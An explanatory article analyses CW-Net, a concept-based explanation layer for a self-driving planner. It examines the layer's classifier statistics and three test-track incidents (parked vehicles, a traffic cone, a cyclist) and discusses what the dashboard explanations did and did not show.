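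A classifier that never detected a stopped vehicle would be right in 877 of the 1,000 cases, far more often than CW-Net's, but it would provide no information. CW-Net's classifier provides some, because it detects ASV in 89% of the cases where the concept applies and in about half of those where it does not. The chance of a stopped vehicle is 12% before looking at the classifier's result, 20% if it detects one and 3% if it does not. The classifier is thus more useful for ruling out a stopped vehicle than for establishing that one is there.

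If the classifier detects ASV in half of all cases with no stopped vehicle, a high ASV value on the dashboard when the car halts on an empty stretch is weak evidence that the planner has mistaken something for a stopped vehicle. The value would often have been high anyway, including when the car was driving normally. It becomes good evidence only if it is clearly higher at the strange stop than in similar places where the car drives on.

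These numbers do not translate directly into errors on the dashboard. They come from converting each probability to a yes or a no, but a driver sees a percentage, and a reading of 95% may well be more reliable than one of 55%. The dashboard also describes only the planner's chosen path. If the held-back cases include rejected paths, as the training data do, the error rate on chosen paths could be higher or lower. The held-back 5% also comes from the same collection of driving as the rest, so CW-Net would probably make more errors in a new city.

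### A car park and an open track

CW-Net chose the same path as the black-box planner about 19 times in 20, even though its concept names were often wrong. This is possible because a concept's score that rises in the right places helps the reward layer rank paths whether or not its label fits. Leakage is one possible explanation.

Kenny and colleagues also found that the concept readings in a car park differed from those on an open track. This is somewhat reassuring, because if the classifier produced the same values everywhere, its display would be uninformative and the planner could not use the concepts to respond to the car's surroundings.

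However, comparing two places is a weak test of whether a concept's name describes what the output responds to. A car park differs from an open track in its parked vehicles, lane markings, driving speeds and layout, and an output that responded to any of these would change too. A value labelled "close to another vehicle" could rise in the car park because the car was moving slowly. A stricter test would keep the place and the car's approach the same and add or remove a single vehicle.

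### When a wrong name is informative

Kenny and colleagues argue that the low scores also provide information about the planner. The classifier receives only the planner's own numbers, so in their view, its failure to distinguish scenes with a concept from scenes without it suggests that the planner does not separate those scenes either.

The F1 of 0.00 for BIKE correctly reflects a gap in the planner. The Rundown AI reports from the published paper that the experimental planner was not configured to use cyclists as an input, and no classifier can find a cyclist in numbers computed without cyclist data. A low BIKE value is therefore normal for this planner on any road, whether or not a cyclist is there.

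The reply is weaker for ASV, because the classifier could have failed for reasons unrelated to the planner. Its training gave equal weight to labeling concepts and ranking paths, so it may have lost some accuracy in the labels in order to rank paths better. A small or poorly trained classifier can also miss a pattern in its input. The focal loss, which concentrates on difficult cases, may have made the classifier detect rare concepts too readily. In each of these cases, the planner could represent stopped vehicles well even though the dashboard's labels were wrong.

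Training a new classifier on the same frozen numbers, solely to name the concepts, could distinguish these causes. If it recognised stopped vehicles much more accurately than CW-Net did, the numbers contained the information and CW-Net is responsible for the poor score. If even a powerful classifier failed, a second one could be trained on the original list of objects, to check whether the labels were faulty or too hard to learn. If the second classifier succeeded, the encoders must have lost the information, and the reply would hold.

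If a wrong label always counts as a discovery about the planner, no result could show that the labels are bad. The reply therefore needs support from outside the display, such as knowledge of the planner's inputs, and it has that support for BIKE.

### What "accurate" means

The MIT News article on CW-Net calls the system's explanations "accurate" and says that it identifies concepts accurately. If this means that the names match what is happening on the road, the preprint's figures contradict it, because a label that is right one time in five when it appears is not accurate in any ordinary sense.

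The classifier may score better in the published version. MIT's figure of 130 million training examples matches neither dataset in the preprint, so the researchers may have retrained the classifier on other data. The Rundown AI reports that the published paper's supplementary results still show errors in naming concepts, but it gives no figures.

The word can also mean that an explanation correctly describes how the planner reached its decision. MIT News quotes Kenny as saying that causal faithfulness "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". The design guarantees that the value displayed as ASV was used to score the path, but not that the value represents a stopped vehicle. A driver who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" will assume that it does.

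## The car that stopped beside parked vehicles

Kenny and colleagues used the test track to find out whether seeing the concepts would change what a safety driver believed about the car. The 2024 preprint describes three incidents in which it did. In one, the car kept stopping near parked vehicles, and the driver thought it was stopping for something else. These details come from the preprint, since MIT News and Tomov describe only other incidents from the track.

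The researchers chose these incidents because the explanations had proved useful in them. The incidents can therefore show how an explanation helps a driver, but not how often explanations help or mislead drivers.

### Inside the test car

In all the track tests, the safety driver watched over the car, the support engineer loaded CW-Net and set the destination for each run, and the researcher directed the testing. Lab2Car, software for running experimental planners on real vehicles, connected the planner to the rest of the car.

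The dashboard showed the detected objects, the planner's chosen path in green and the concept percentages together, so the people in the car could compare them. For example, if the green path continued ahead while the car stood still, something other than the planner was probably keeping it stopped. The Rundown AI reports from the researchers' project page that drivers needed time to learn to interpret the percentages.

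The concepts on the screen depended on which set the team had used to train the classifier. BIKE is in a different set from CLOSE and ASV, so no classifier trained on just one set could display all three, although the preprint's diagrams show them side by side.

### The stops before the pickup zone

The car repeatedly stopped shortly before a pickup and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, which was a sensible guess because the planner had learned by imitating human drivers, who often stop at such places.

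The dashboard showed a high probability for CLOSE, the concept "close to another vehicle", and there were parked vehicles next to the car. This suggested that the planner might be stopping because of those vehicles rather than the zone.

A driver who thinks the zone caused the stop will expect the car to stop at the next zone, even an empty one, and will relax on a street lined with parked cars. If the driver thinks the parked vehicles caused it, they will expect the reverse and will try to get the car moving by giving it more room.

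The driver manually drove the car to a spot farther from the parked vehicles, then switched self-driving mode back on. The CLOSE probability fell and the car drove on. Kenny and colleagues concluded that the nearby vehicles had caused the stops.

For this study, the researchers labelled a training case CLOSE if the car was within 3 metres of another vehicle. This definition fits the incident better than the older DriveIRL rule, which measured the time gap to the vehicle ahead and would not have counted a car parked alongside. But a car driving between two rows of parked cars is within 3 metres of one much of the time and normally keeps going, so even a correct CLOSE reading is not enough to explain a stop.

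### The link between CLOSE and speed

Kenny and colleagues also found that CLOSE correlated with the car's speed across their tests, and that the intercept of the fitted relation accurately predicted when the car stopped and started in this incident. They do not state the intercept's value in the text.

If they fitted a straight line, it has the form

$$\text{CLOSE} = a + b \times \text{speed}$$

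where b is negative, because CLOSE was high when the car was stuck and lower when it moved. The intercept, a, is the CLOSE probability that the line associates with a speed of zero, so it can serve as a threshold. Suppose a is 0.90 and b is −0.05 for each metre per second. A reading of 0.92 would then go with a stationary car, and a reading of 0.85 with a car moving at 1 metre per second. These numbers are invented.

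A good fit shows that CLOSE and speed changed together, but either could have caused the other. The classifier evaluates a path and a scene together, and the path includes the car's planned speed. Vehicles mostly come within 3 metres of one another in queues and car parks, where everybody drives slowly, so the classifier may have learned to treat low speed as a sign of closeness. In that case CLOSE would drop whenever the planned path had the car pull away, regardless of why it had stopped.

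The order of events could help distinguish these explanations. If CLOSE fell while the planner was still choosing to stay stopped, the new position must have lowered it. If it fell only when the planner chose a moving path, the new speed could have lowered it. The preprint's plots show three-second rolling averages, which can hide the order of two changes that happen within a second or two of each other.

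### A concept that the planner did not use

According to a footnote in the preprint, this test used the parallel version of CW-Net. The black-box planner drove the car as before, and the concepts only appeared on the screen.

Both versions start from the row of numbers that the joint encoder, E, produces for each candidate trajectory. If z<sub>i</sub> stands for that row, the parallel version uses it twice:

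$$r_i = R(z_i), \qquad c_i = C(z_i)$$

The original reward layer's score, r<sub>i</sub>, determines the path, and the concept classifier's probabilities, c<sub>i</sub>, are only shown on the dashboard. In the main version, the score is R'(C(z<sub>i</sub>)) instead.

Setting CLOSE to zero for every path in the main version would change the scores, and the car might drive on. In the parallel version, the same change would affect only the number on the screen and the car would stay where it was, so the CLOSE value cannot have caused the stops before the pickup zone.

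The parked vehicles may still have caused both the high CLOSE probability and the low score for driving on, if the row of numbers contains information about nearby vehicles that both C and R use. The explanation would then be right about the planner, even though the planner didn't use the concept itself. But the row could also contain information about the pickup zone. If C responded to the vehicles and R responded to the zone, the dashboard would look the same.

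Tomov writes that CW-Net's explanations are "directly determining driving behavior" and that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking. That is true of the main version but not of the parallel version used in this test. The Rundown AI limits the claim to CW-Net's "principal architecture". The preprint goes too far in treating the display as evidence that the planner stopped because it detected a nearby vehicle. Its methods section acknowledges that the parallel version may be less faithful to the planner's reasoning, but argues that explanations of this kind are often faithful in practice.

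A company that does not want to change a planner it has already tested has good reasons to prefer the parallel version. This version is simpler to add, and because it leaves the planner unchanged, it cannot make the driving worse. Its display also concerns the company's own planner, while the main version explains the choices of a close copy, which picked a different path in 5 or 6% of cases.

However, the design no longer guarantees any link between the concept and the car's decision, so someone has to establish that link by experiment. This makes the driver's decision to move the car more important here than it would have been with the main version.

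### Why a high reading was weak evidence

CLOSE was also one of the less reliable concepts. Its precision in the preprint was 0.10, so nine out of ten detections were false alarms. Combining this with its accuracy and recall, as for ASV, shows that the classifier detected CLOSE in about 58% of cases where no vehicle was that near. These figures are for the main version. The classifier in the parallel version did not have to help rank paths, so it may have identified situations somewhat better.

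In this incident, the vehicles beside the car were plainly visible, so the question was whether the planner was reacting to them, not whether they were there. A concept that scores high nearly everywhere does little to answer that, because it would probably have scored high here whatever caused the stop.

Kenny and colleagues report that the car had "a large bias" towards CLOSE and towards the concept for being stopped. They think the planner often confused its surroundings with training scenes in which a car was near other vehicles and had to stop. They suspect this partly explains why the car generally drove slowly in their tests, but say that confirming it would take a long validation process.

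The study's comparison of a crowded car park with an open track shows the bias. CLOSE readings ranged from about 50% to 100% across the two places. The average was higher in the car park, as it should be, but only by 0.17 standard deviations. If the readings followed a bell curve, a random reading from the car park would be higher than one from the track only about 55% of the time.

The fall in CLOSE after the driver moved the car is therefore better evidence than the high reading before it. It is weaker evidence if CLOSE often varied by the same amount while the car stood still, because the drop could then be chance.

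The choice of concepts also favoured one of the two explanations. The eight concepts include CLOSE but none for a pickup and drop-off zone. If the planner had stopped because of the zone, the dashboard could not have shown that, and some other concept would still have had the highest percentage.

The set of ten does include such zones, and its classifier detected them fairly well by the standards of this study, with an F1 score of 0.44, the third highest of the ten. The planner's numbers therefore contained some information about pickup zones, or about things that often go with them, such as slow traffic. This makes the driver's first guess more plausible than it looked from the dashboard. But the set of ten leaves out CLOSE, so neither classifier could show both possible causes side by side.

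### What moving the car rules out

The car drove on after the move, so it had not broken down, and neither the destination nor the overall route was keeping it still. Something about its earlier position, or how it had got there, must have contributed to the stop.

Moving the car changed both its distance from the parked vehicles and its position relative to the zone. If the driver moved the car sideways, and it then drove through the zone, the zone alone was not enough to stop it. If the driver moved it forward, past the point where it had been stopping, the zone could still have been the cause. The preprint describes the move only as taking the car farther from the parked cars.

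Switching self-driving mode off and on again may also have helped. In the preprint's simulations, the planner covered only 74% of the human driver's distance when it started from rest, compared with 94% when it was following a lane. A car that had stopped for a temporary reason might therefore have failed to start again, and restarting self-driving mode from a slightly different place could have got it moving. This could explain why the car got stuck, but not why it kept stopping at the same spot.

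The move thus made the parked vehicles a more likely cause but didn't rule out the zone. That may have been enough for the driver, since giving the car more room got it going again. A researcher who wants to know why the planner stopped the car needs a test that changes one thing at a time.

The simplest would be to drive the parked vehicles away and let the car approach the zone again from the same starting point and at the same speed. A second test would park the vehicles in the same arrangement along a similar stretch with no zone. Together, the two tests would separate the main possibilities:

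| Test | If the vehicles alone cause the stop | If the zone alone causes it | If it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone without parked vehicles | Drives on | Stops | Drives on |
| Parked vehicles without a zone | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |

The team would need to repeat each test several times, because a planner that has trouble pulling away may not behave the same way on every run.

Engineers could do part of this work without a car. They could take the recording of a stop, delete the parked vehicles from the planner's list of objects, and have it score its 146 candidate trajectories again. If the best path changed from standing still to driving on, the vehicles were keeping the planner from moving. Deleting them one at a time would show which mattered. The engineers could also check whether the planner's map marks pickup zones. If it does not, the planner had no direct information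 that one was there.

This kind of replay covers only the planner. If the car's backup safety systems, rather than the planner, were reacting to the parked vehicles, the replay would show the planner choosing to drive on even with the vehicles still on its list.

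## The car that braked at a traffic cone

At another spot on the test course, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, although no vehicle was in front of it. The safety driver blamed the cone, which was a sensible guess. A study by UC Irvine researchers found that a box, bicycle, bin or traffic cone at the roadside could make a driverless car stop abruptly (UC Irvine, 2022).

The dashboard showed the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" (ASV) peaking shortly before the car stopped. Kenny and colleagues therefore considered a second possibility, that the planner had matched the scene to training scenes with a stopped vehicle ahead and stopped the car as it would in those.

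Without the cone, the car should drive past if the driver was right, but still stop if the planner was reacting to a vehicle that did not exist. The team removed the cone and repeated the approach, and the car stopped at the same place.

Moving the cone to test why the car braked doesn't require CW-Net, but a driver who is already sure of the cause has little reason to try it. The ASV reading gave the people in the car a reason to doubt that they knew the cause.

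### Comparing the two stops

The car could stop at the same place in both runs but brake earlier and more gently with the cone there. Kenny and colleagues therefore compared how speed and ASV changed over time in the two runs.

Comparing the runs second by second would exaggerate small differences in timing. Suppose ASV reads 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 in one run and 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 in the other. Both runs have the same brief peak, but it comes one reading earlier in the second run, so the two middle readings differ by 0.7 and 0.6.

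Time warping corrects for this by stretching or compressing parts of each run until the two curves line up as well as possible. In the example, it pairs both of the first run's opening readings with the single opening reading of the second run, and then pairs peak with peak. It never changes the order of the readings. The distance between the runs is then

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_j (a_j - b_j)^2}$$

where a<sub>j</sub> and b<sub>j</sub> are the two readings in pair j. Without warping, the distance in the example is 0.92. With warping, it is zero.

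In the preprint, the distance between the runs with and without the cone was 1.12 for ASV and 1.6 for speed, while the average for random events was above 200. The preprint calls these distances "L2 similarities", but a smaller number means a closer match.

The distance adds up over a whole run, so its meaning depends on the number of pairs. With 100 pairs, 1.12 would mean a typical difference of about 11 percentage points in ASV, and 1.6 would mean a typical difference of 0.16 metres per second in speed, both of which would be close matches.

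The figure of 200 is harder to interpret. Two probabilities never differ by more than 1, so an ASV distance of 200 would require at least 40,000 pairs of probabilities, or more than half an hour of driving at ten readings per second. The random comparison must use either another scale, such as percentages, or much longer recordings. Dividing 200 by 1.12 therefore does not meaningfully measure how alike the two stops were.

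Random events are also a weak baseline. A car spends most of a drive doing something other than stopping, so nearly any two stops will look more alike than two random stretches of driving. The car's other stops on the same course would make a stricter baseline. If two unrelated stops there were typically 1.5 apart, a distance of 1.12 would be only weak evidence that these two had the same cause. The location is better evidence, because a car braking at random would be unlikely to brake within the same few metres twice.

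### ASV and braking across the tests

Kenny and colleagues found that the car tended to slow down when ASV spiked above 0.5 across their tests, not only at this spot, and they call the concept a powerful predictor of braking. A safety driver who sees ASV jump can expect that the car will probably slow, even without knowing why.

As with CLOSE and the car's speed, the causation could also be reversed. Human drivers usually slow down as they approach a stopped vehicle, so the classifier may have learned to treat a slowing path as a sign of one. ASV would then spike whenever the planner selected a braking path, whatever the reason. The training data should reduce this effect somewhat, since they also include paths that approach a stopped vehicle at full speed.

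The timing of the ASV peak at the cone fits both accounts. A car slows for some time before it stops, so a peak "shortly before" the stop may have come after braking began. Telling the accounts apart depends on whether ASV rose before the planner first chose a slower path.

### What removing the cone rules out

At the pickup zone, the driver had changed several things at once by moving the car. Here the team changed only the cone, so the result is clearer. The car did not need the cone in order to stop.

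Everything else stayed the same, including the shape of the road, the map, the route and the rest of the car's software. Any of these could have caused the stop. For example, if a map error had marked that point as the end of the route, the car would have stopped there with or without the cone, and its speed profiles would have been nearly identical. The ASV profiles would have matched too, because the classifier was evaluating almost the same scene and the same paths. The runs would be expected to match this closely if anything other than the cone had caused the stop.

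The case for ASV as the cause depends instead on CW-Net's design. The preprint mentions the parallel version only for the stops at the pickup zone, so the cone test presumably used the main version, in which the reward layer scores paths from the concept probabilities alone. If so, ASV contributed to the scores, but so did every other concept. The design ensures that the planner's preference for a path came from the concepts, but it does not identify which concept made the difference, and the concept with the most striking percentage may not have been responsible.

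In the preprint's tests, the classifier also detected ASV in about half of the cases where the concept did not apply.

### Right about the planner, wrong about the road

If Kenny and colleagues are right that ASV caused the stop, "approaching stopped vehicle" correctly explained the car's decision even though it misdescribed the road. Similarly, a driver who brakes after mistaking a plastic bag for a dog can honestly say, "I braked because I saw a dog," which gives the real reason for braking even though there was no dog.

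Whether the label fits the road and whether it gives the real reason for braking are separate matters, so there are four possible cases when the car brakes with a high ASV reading:

| | A vehicle has stopped ahead | No vehicle has stopped ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **ASV caused the braking** | The explanation is faithful, and the label is true | The explanation is faithful, but the label is false |
| **Something else caused the braking** | The label is true, but the explanation is unfaithful | The explanation is unfaithful, and the label is false |

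According to the researchers' explanation, the stop at the cone belongs in the top right cell. A driver can see which column applies by looking through the windscreen, but needs an experiment or knowledge of the software to work out the row, because the dashboard looks the same in both rows.

The dashboard can also help engineers find which part of the software caused the mistake. If its map of detected objects includes a stopped vehicle that is not on the road, the perception system made the error and the planner responded appropriately to incorrect data. If the map shows nothing there and ASV is high, the planner made the error. Tomov attributes the mistake to the planner, which he describes as "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle based on its past training data.

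It is still unclear what about this spot the planner associated with a stopped vehicle. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can report a resemblance to the ASV scenes in its training data but cannot explain the resemblance. They say that knowing which part of the training data is influencing the car can still help researchers improve the model. An engineer investigating the cone incident could start with the ASV scenes, though there may be thousands of them.

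The preprint suggests combining concepts with the prototypes of the earlier PW-Net, so that a system could also point to a specific past scene. If the closest match to the empty stretch was a bus waiting beside a similar kerb, the engineer could check whether the kerb was responsible.

### The incident the researchers left out

The preprint's methods section mentions a fourth incident that the main results leave out. It also involved phantom braking and the ASV concept, so it would have looked much like the stop at the cone to a driver watching the dashboard. When the researchers analysed it further, they found that the trajectory generator, the part of the planner that proposes candidate trajectories, had failed, and that ASV had not caused the braking.

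CW-Net's design allows this because the reward layer can rank the candidate paths but cannot add new ones. If the generator goes wrong and all 146 candidates stop within 20 metres, the reward layer still uses ASV to choose among them, and the dashboard still shows the chosen path's ASV value. But the car will brake whatever that value is, because changing it could only replace one braking path with another.

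The claim of causal faithfulness therefore covers only the choice between paths. The generator decides which paths are available before any concept has a value. Tomov's statement that a concept triggers the braking whenever the car brakes is too strong even for the main version of CW-Net.

A fault in the generator might also help explain why average ASV readings in the preprint were slightly higher (by 0.20 standard deviations) on the large open track than in the smaller car park. One might expect a concept about stopped vehicles to read higher in the car park. If the generator sometimes made the car brake on open stretches, and ASV rose with the braking, the track's average would increase.

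Kenny and colleagues write that one could credit the explanation with leading them to the fault, and that it ultimately did lead them there, but they chose to omit the incident. Their point is fair, since a strange reading can be worth investigating even when its label is wrong. However, an engineer who believed the label would have first looked for the fault in the wrong part of the planner.

The researchers had already shown this incident to participants in their online experiment. As with the other three incidents, people who saw the concept explanation agreed significantly less with the driver's first guess than people who saw a generic statement, even though in this case the explanation named the wrong cause.

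The omission also makes the cause of the cone incident less certain. ASV accompanied phantom braking in at least two incidents, and in one of them the researchers later found a different cause. They do not report a similar check of the generator for the stop at the cone. An engineer could easily do one by looking through the recorded candidates for one that drove past the cone at normal speed, which would show that the planner had that option and didn't choose it.

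### Changing ASV and nothing else

To find out whether ASV caused the stop, the researchers would need to change only its value and rerun the planner. They could do this on a computer, using a recording of the moment just before the car began to brake.

An engineer would replace the ASV value of every candidate trajectory with the same low number, such as the value ASV had at a similar spot where the car drove on. The reward layer would then score all the candidates again. If c<sub>i</sub> stands for the original concept probabilities of path i, and c<sub>i</sub>* for the same probabilities with the new ASV value, the test compares

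$$\text{the path with the highest } R'(c_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \text{the path with the highest } R'(c_i^*)$$

If the planner's best path changes from braking to driving on, ASV was necessary for the stop. If the best path is still to brake, something else was enough to stop the car.

The next table applies the test to two invented stops. It uses only two paths and two concepts to keep the arithmetic short, and the score is ASV minus CLOSE.

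| Stop | Path | ASV | CLOSE | Score | Score with ASV set to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Brake | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| A | Drive on | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| B | Brake | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| B | Drive on | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

At both stops, the planner brakes and the dashboard shows the driver an ASV reading of 90%. At stop A, the planner would keep going if ASV were lower, so ASV caused the braking. At stop B, the planner would still brake with a lower ASV because keeping going has a much higher CLOSE value, so the ASV reading does not explain the braking there.

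The low value has to be realistic because the reward layer learned from combinations of concepts that occur together in driving, and it may give strange scores to a combination absent from its training data. Repeating the test with several ASV values would show whether the result depends on the exact number.

Even a clear result would establish only that the number labelled ASV caused the stop, and that number may also carry information unrelated to stopped vehicles. To check what it responds to, the engineer could add a stopped vehicle to the planner's list of objects at various places along the road and see whether ASV rises each time.

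Outsiders cannot run these tests on the original planner. According to the 2024 preprint, the researchers shared the CW-Net code and the data behind their plots but withheld the trained model's parameters and the videos, citing data privacy and intellectual property.

### Whether anyone repaired the planner

Tomov writes that the explanation helped the researchers "ultimately resolve the car's quirk". He does not describe a repair, and neither do the preprint, MIT News or The Rundown AI. He may mean only that the team had worked out why the car behaved as it did. MIT News quotes Kenny as saying that one could give the data to an engineer "to potentially improve the system".

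The faulty reading would be harder to fix than to find. An engineer could reduce ASV's influence on the scores, but the car might then respond less well to vehicles that had actually stopped. If the fault lay in the frozen encoders, a more lasting fix would probably involve retraining them on recordings of people driving past similar places without stopping. The team would then have to drive the car past the same spot again and check that it still stopped behind a real vehicle.

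### Phantom braking on public roads

Phantom braking also affects cars that people already own. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated it in Teslas from February 2022 to 29 June 2026, according to the agency's case summary, *ODI Resume* (2026). The investigation covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years.

The summary gives a total of 25,900 incidents, or about one for every 27 cars, though some cars may have had several. Most of the reports came from Tesla. Owners sent 1,182 directly to NHTSA, and its *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists each of these. NHTSA recorded no crashes, fires or injuries among the incidents. The Teslas use different software from Motional's test car, so these figures don't indicate how often a planner like the one in the study would brake without cause.

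## The car that stopped for a cyclist its planner ignored

The stops at the pickup zone and the cone were visibly odd, so the people in the car had a reason to look for a cause. In the third incident, the car seemed to do everything right, stopping safely for a cyclist every time. The main sign of trouble was a number on the dashboard that stayed near zero.

Details come from the 2024 preprint unless another source is named. In each test, the safety driver drove the car manually towards a cyclist, then switched on self-driving mode. Labels in one of the preprint's figures indicate that the cyclist was sometimes crossing, sometimes swaying and sometimes stationary. Kenny and colleagues told the driver to switch modes at a speed that felt safe, because that speed determined how fast the car went afterwards.

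In the first round, the driver took a running start from far back. The car stopped each time, and the driver assumed it had done so because it detected the cyclist, according to MIT AeroAstro. But the probability of BIKE ("close to cyclist") stayed below 1% throughout every test. The driver gradually noticed this and began switching to self-driving at lower speeds. In the second round, the car started from a standstill, closer to the cyclist.

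Kenny and colleagues worked out the cause afterwards. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner's input features did not represent cyclists properly. The planner chose paths that would have hit the cyclist. Rule-based safety systems, separate from the planner, overruled it and stopped the car.

### How another system can overrule the planner

Rules can intervene before the planner scores its paths or after it has chosen one. The safety filter that Phan-Minh and colleagues built for DriveIRL removes dangerous paths before scoring. In the cyclist tests, the planner chose a path leading to a collision, so no such filter had caught it, and the intervention came after the choice.

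Software such as Lab2Car, which connected the planner to the test car, can intervene at that stage. Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lab2Car* that experimental planners often produce paths that are unsafe, uncomfortable or physically impossible for a car to follow. Lab2Car therefore treats the planner's path as a rough sketch and calculates a new path for the car.

Lab2Car first fits a smooth curve through the points of the sketch. Then it uses the detected and predicted positions of other road users to work out how far along the curve and how far to the side of it each one is. In the version that Heim and colleagues tested, a road user within 4 metres of the curve limits where the car can steer. If the road user is within 2 metres, Lab2Car treats them as impossible to pass safely and limits how far forward the car can travel.

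Finally, Lab2Car uses model predictive control, a method that simulates the car's motion over the next few seconds and searches for the best steering and acceleration within the limits. The best path is one that stays close to the sketch while keeping the ride comfortable. If p<sub>front</sub>(t) is the position of the front bumper along the curve at time t, and p<sub>upper</sub>(t) is the forward limit, the new path has to satisfy

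$$p_{\text{front}}(t) < p_{\text{upper}}(t)$$

at each moment it covers. In the following invented example, the car is travelling at 5 metres per second and a cyclist is standing in its lane 18 metres ahead. The planner's path continues at the same speed.

| Time from now | Planner's path | Forward limit | Path the car follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5 m | 18 m | 5 m |
| 2 seconds | 10 m | 18 m | 9 m |
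| 3 seconds | 15 m | 18 m | 12 m |
| 4 seconds | 20 m | 18 m | 14 m |
| 5 seconds | 25 m | 18 m | 15 m |

The planner's path breaks the limit between the third and fourth seconds, so Lab2Car replaces it with one that brakes from the start and ends about 3 metres short of the cyclist. The planner needs no information about the cyclist, because Lab2Car gets the cyclist's position from the perception system.

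Lab2Car's setting determines how much it corrects. "Stay-behind" makes the car give way to anyone it predicts will cross its path, and Heim and colleagues consider it suitable for planners that ignore moving road users. "Stay-ahead" lets the car go first if the planner's path passes in front of the other person. This setting relies on the planner having accounted for that person, so it would be a poor choice for a planner that ignores cyclists. A simpler setting, "Map", keeps the car on the drivable area but disregards other road users.

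Heim and colleagues tried these settings on a private track with Urban Driver, a planner trained to imitate human driving. With the Map setting, Urban Driver twice failed to stop for a vehicle ahead, and the safety driver had to take over. When they repeated the scenarios with stay-behind, the car stopped safely. Someone who saw only the later runs might have concluded that Urban Driver was good at stopping.

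### Which system stopped the car

Something other than Lab2Car may have stopped the car for the cyclist. The preprint attributes the stops to the car's "built-in rule-based systems" and does not give Lab2Car's setting. Tomov mentions only a safety backup system. MIT AeroAstro describes an emergency braking procedure that started when the car got too close. This sounds more like a separate last-moment brake than like stay-behind, which plans a stop several seconds ahead. If the team used the Map setting, Lab2Car would have sent the car a path towards the cyclist, and the emergency brake would have stopped it.

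The distinction matters for safety because a system that starts braking early has time to correct its mistakes as new data arrive, while an emergency brake has very little time. If the emergency brake stopped the car, the tests came closer to a collision than the safe stops suggested.

Backup systems can also fail. In simulations of Urban Driver following a lane, changing from Map to stay-behind reduced front collisions from about 63 to 10 per 1,000 scenarios. Heim and colleagues say the number cannot reach zero because Lab2Car relies on predictions of other people's behaviour, which may be wrong. The change also cut the distance the car covered from 214 to 112 metres per scenario, so a company can't simply make its backup as cautious as possible.

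*SafetyNet* (2021) reports a similar experience with another learned planner in downtown San Francisco. A fallback layer took control for about 7.9% of the driving time but still missed a small share of the planner's failures. In one example, the planner had brought the car close to the edge of its lane just as an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback path didn't leave a comfortable gap.

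### Explaining the planner and explaining the car

Like the cone test, the cyclist tests presumably used the main version of CW-Net. If so, the concepts determined which path the planner chose, as the claim of causal faithfulness requires, but they did not explain why the car stopped.

The car's movement depends on two steps. If S stands for whatever safety systems act after the planner, and s for the scene they receive, the steps are

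$$\hat{\tau} = \text{the candidate with the highest } R'(C(E(h, \tau_i))), \qquad \tau_{\text{car}} = S(\hat{\tau}, s)$$

CW-Net explains the choice of τ̂, the planner's path. The explanation also applies to the car's behavior when S leaves that path almost unchanged, but if S stops the car when the planner would have driven on, the concepts explain a decision the car did not carry out.

Suppose "close to pedestrian" had read 60% while the car stopped in front of the cyclist. A driver would naturally have concluded that the car stopped because it had mistaken the cyclist for a pedestrian. That explanation would have been wrong even if the reward layer had used exactly that value, because the planner had chosen to keep going.

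CW-Net is designed to explain the planner's choices, but other systems can also control the vehicle. MIT AeroAstro's statement that CW-Net "ensures the concepts faithfully explain the vehicle's actions" is therefore too broad. The same post reports that a backup system braked for the cyclist, so Tomov's claim that a concept triggers all the braking is also wrong in this case.

An engineer can check for an override without using concepts. Heim and colleagues recommend comparing the planner's sketch with the final path to reveal unsafe behaviour "masked by Lab2Car". In the invented example above, the two paths are 10 metres apart after five seconds. Whenever the gap became large, a dashboard could warn the driver that the planner was no longer determining the car's movement. If a separate emergency brake acts after Lab2Car, the comparison would have to use the car's actual motion.

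The test car's dashboard already showed part of this information, because the green line marking the planner's path should have run into the cyclist while the car was stopping. The preprint doesn't mention anyone noticing this during the tests. A line on a map may be easy to miss when a driver is watching a cyclist through the windscreen, whereas the low BIKE reading was there for the whole approach.

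Simulation can also separate the planner from the rest of the car. *TreeIRL* (2025), a later Motional paper, points out that nuPlan simulates only the planner, while a more demanding simulator called Object Sim runs the car's entire software. A planner that ignored cyclists could hit one in nuPlan but appear to stop correctly in Object Sim. The full simulation better predicts how the car will behave, but it can hide the planner's mistakes for the same reason the track tests did.

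### How much the low reading showed

Before anyone had analysed the planner, a BIKE reading below 1% had several possible explanations. The planner might have had no information about the cyclist, or it might have had the information but a badly trained concept classifier failed to recognise it. The planner might also have responded correctly by choosing a path that stopped well short of the cyclist, since the dashboard shows concepts only for the chosen path. The green line could have ruled out this last explanation, but it could not show whether the planner lacked the information or the classifier was poor.

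BIKE's poor results on the held-back data don't distinguish them either. The classifier detected BIKE in 42% of the cases where it applied, but its F1 score rounds to 0.00 because false alarms outnumbered correct detections by roughly 200 to 1 or more. Whether 42% is better than guessing depends on how often the classifier detected BIKE when no cyclist was near. If it did so in 42% of those cases too, its detections contained no information about cyclists.

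The preprint's accuracy figures should be enough to work this out, but they appear to be mislabelled. For all 13 concepts with full results, the reported accuracy equals, to within rounding, the average of precision and recall, which is a different quantity. Any false-alarm rate calculated from those figures is therefore unreliable, including about one half for ASV and 58% for CLOSE. The reported precision of both concepts is still low.

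A control test would have been more informative. As with the cone, the team could have repeated the approach without the cyclist. If BIKE had still stayed below 1%, that would have shown that its reading did not depend on the cyclist. If the car had then driven on, as expected, that would have confirmed that something in the car was responding to the cyclist even though BIKE was not. The preprint does not report such a test.

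The driver therefore had good reason to be suspicious but not enough evidence to know what was wrong. The Rundown AI similarly notes that the display prompted caution before the investigators established the full cause.

### What the later analysis added

The later analysis of the planner's inputs found no usable cyclist data, so training the classifier further would not have helped. The classifier could still respond to things that tend to accompany cyclists, such as certain streets or speeds, which might explain some of its correct detections on the held-out data.

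In the preprint's conclusion, Kenny and colleagues suggest instead that the training data may have contained too few cyclists, or that the focal loss, meant to help with rare cases, was ineffective. Missing inputs are the better-supported explanation, because they report this as the finding of their analysis and The Rundown AI reports the same from the published paper.

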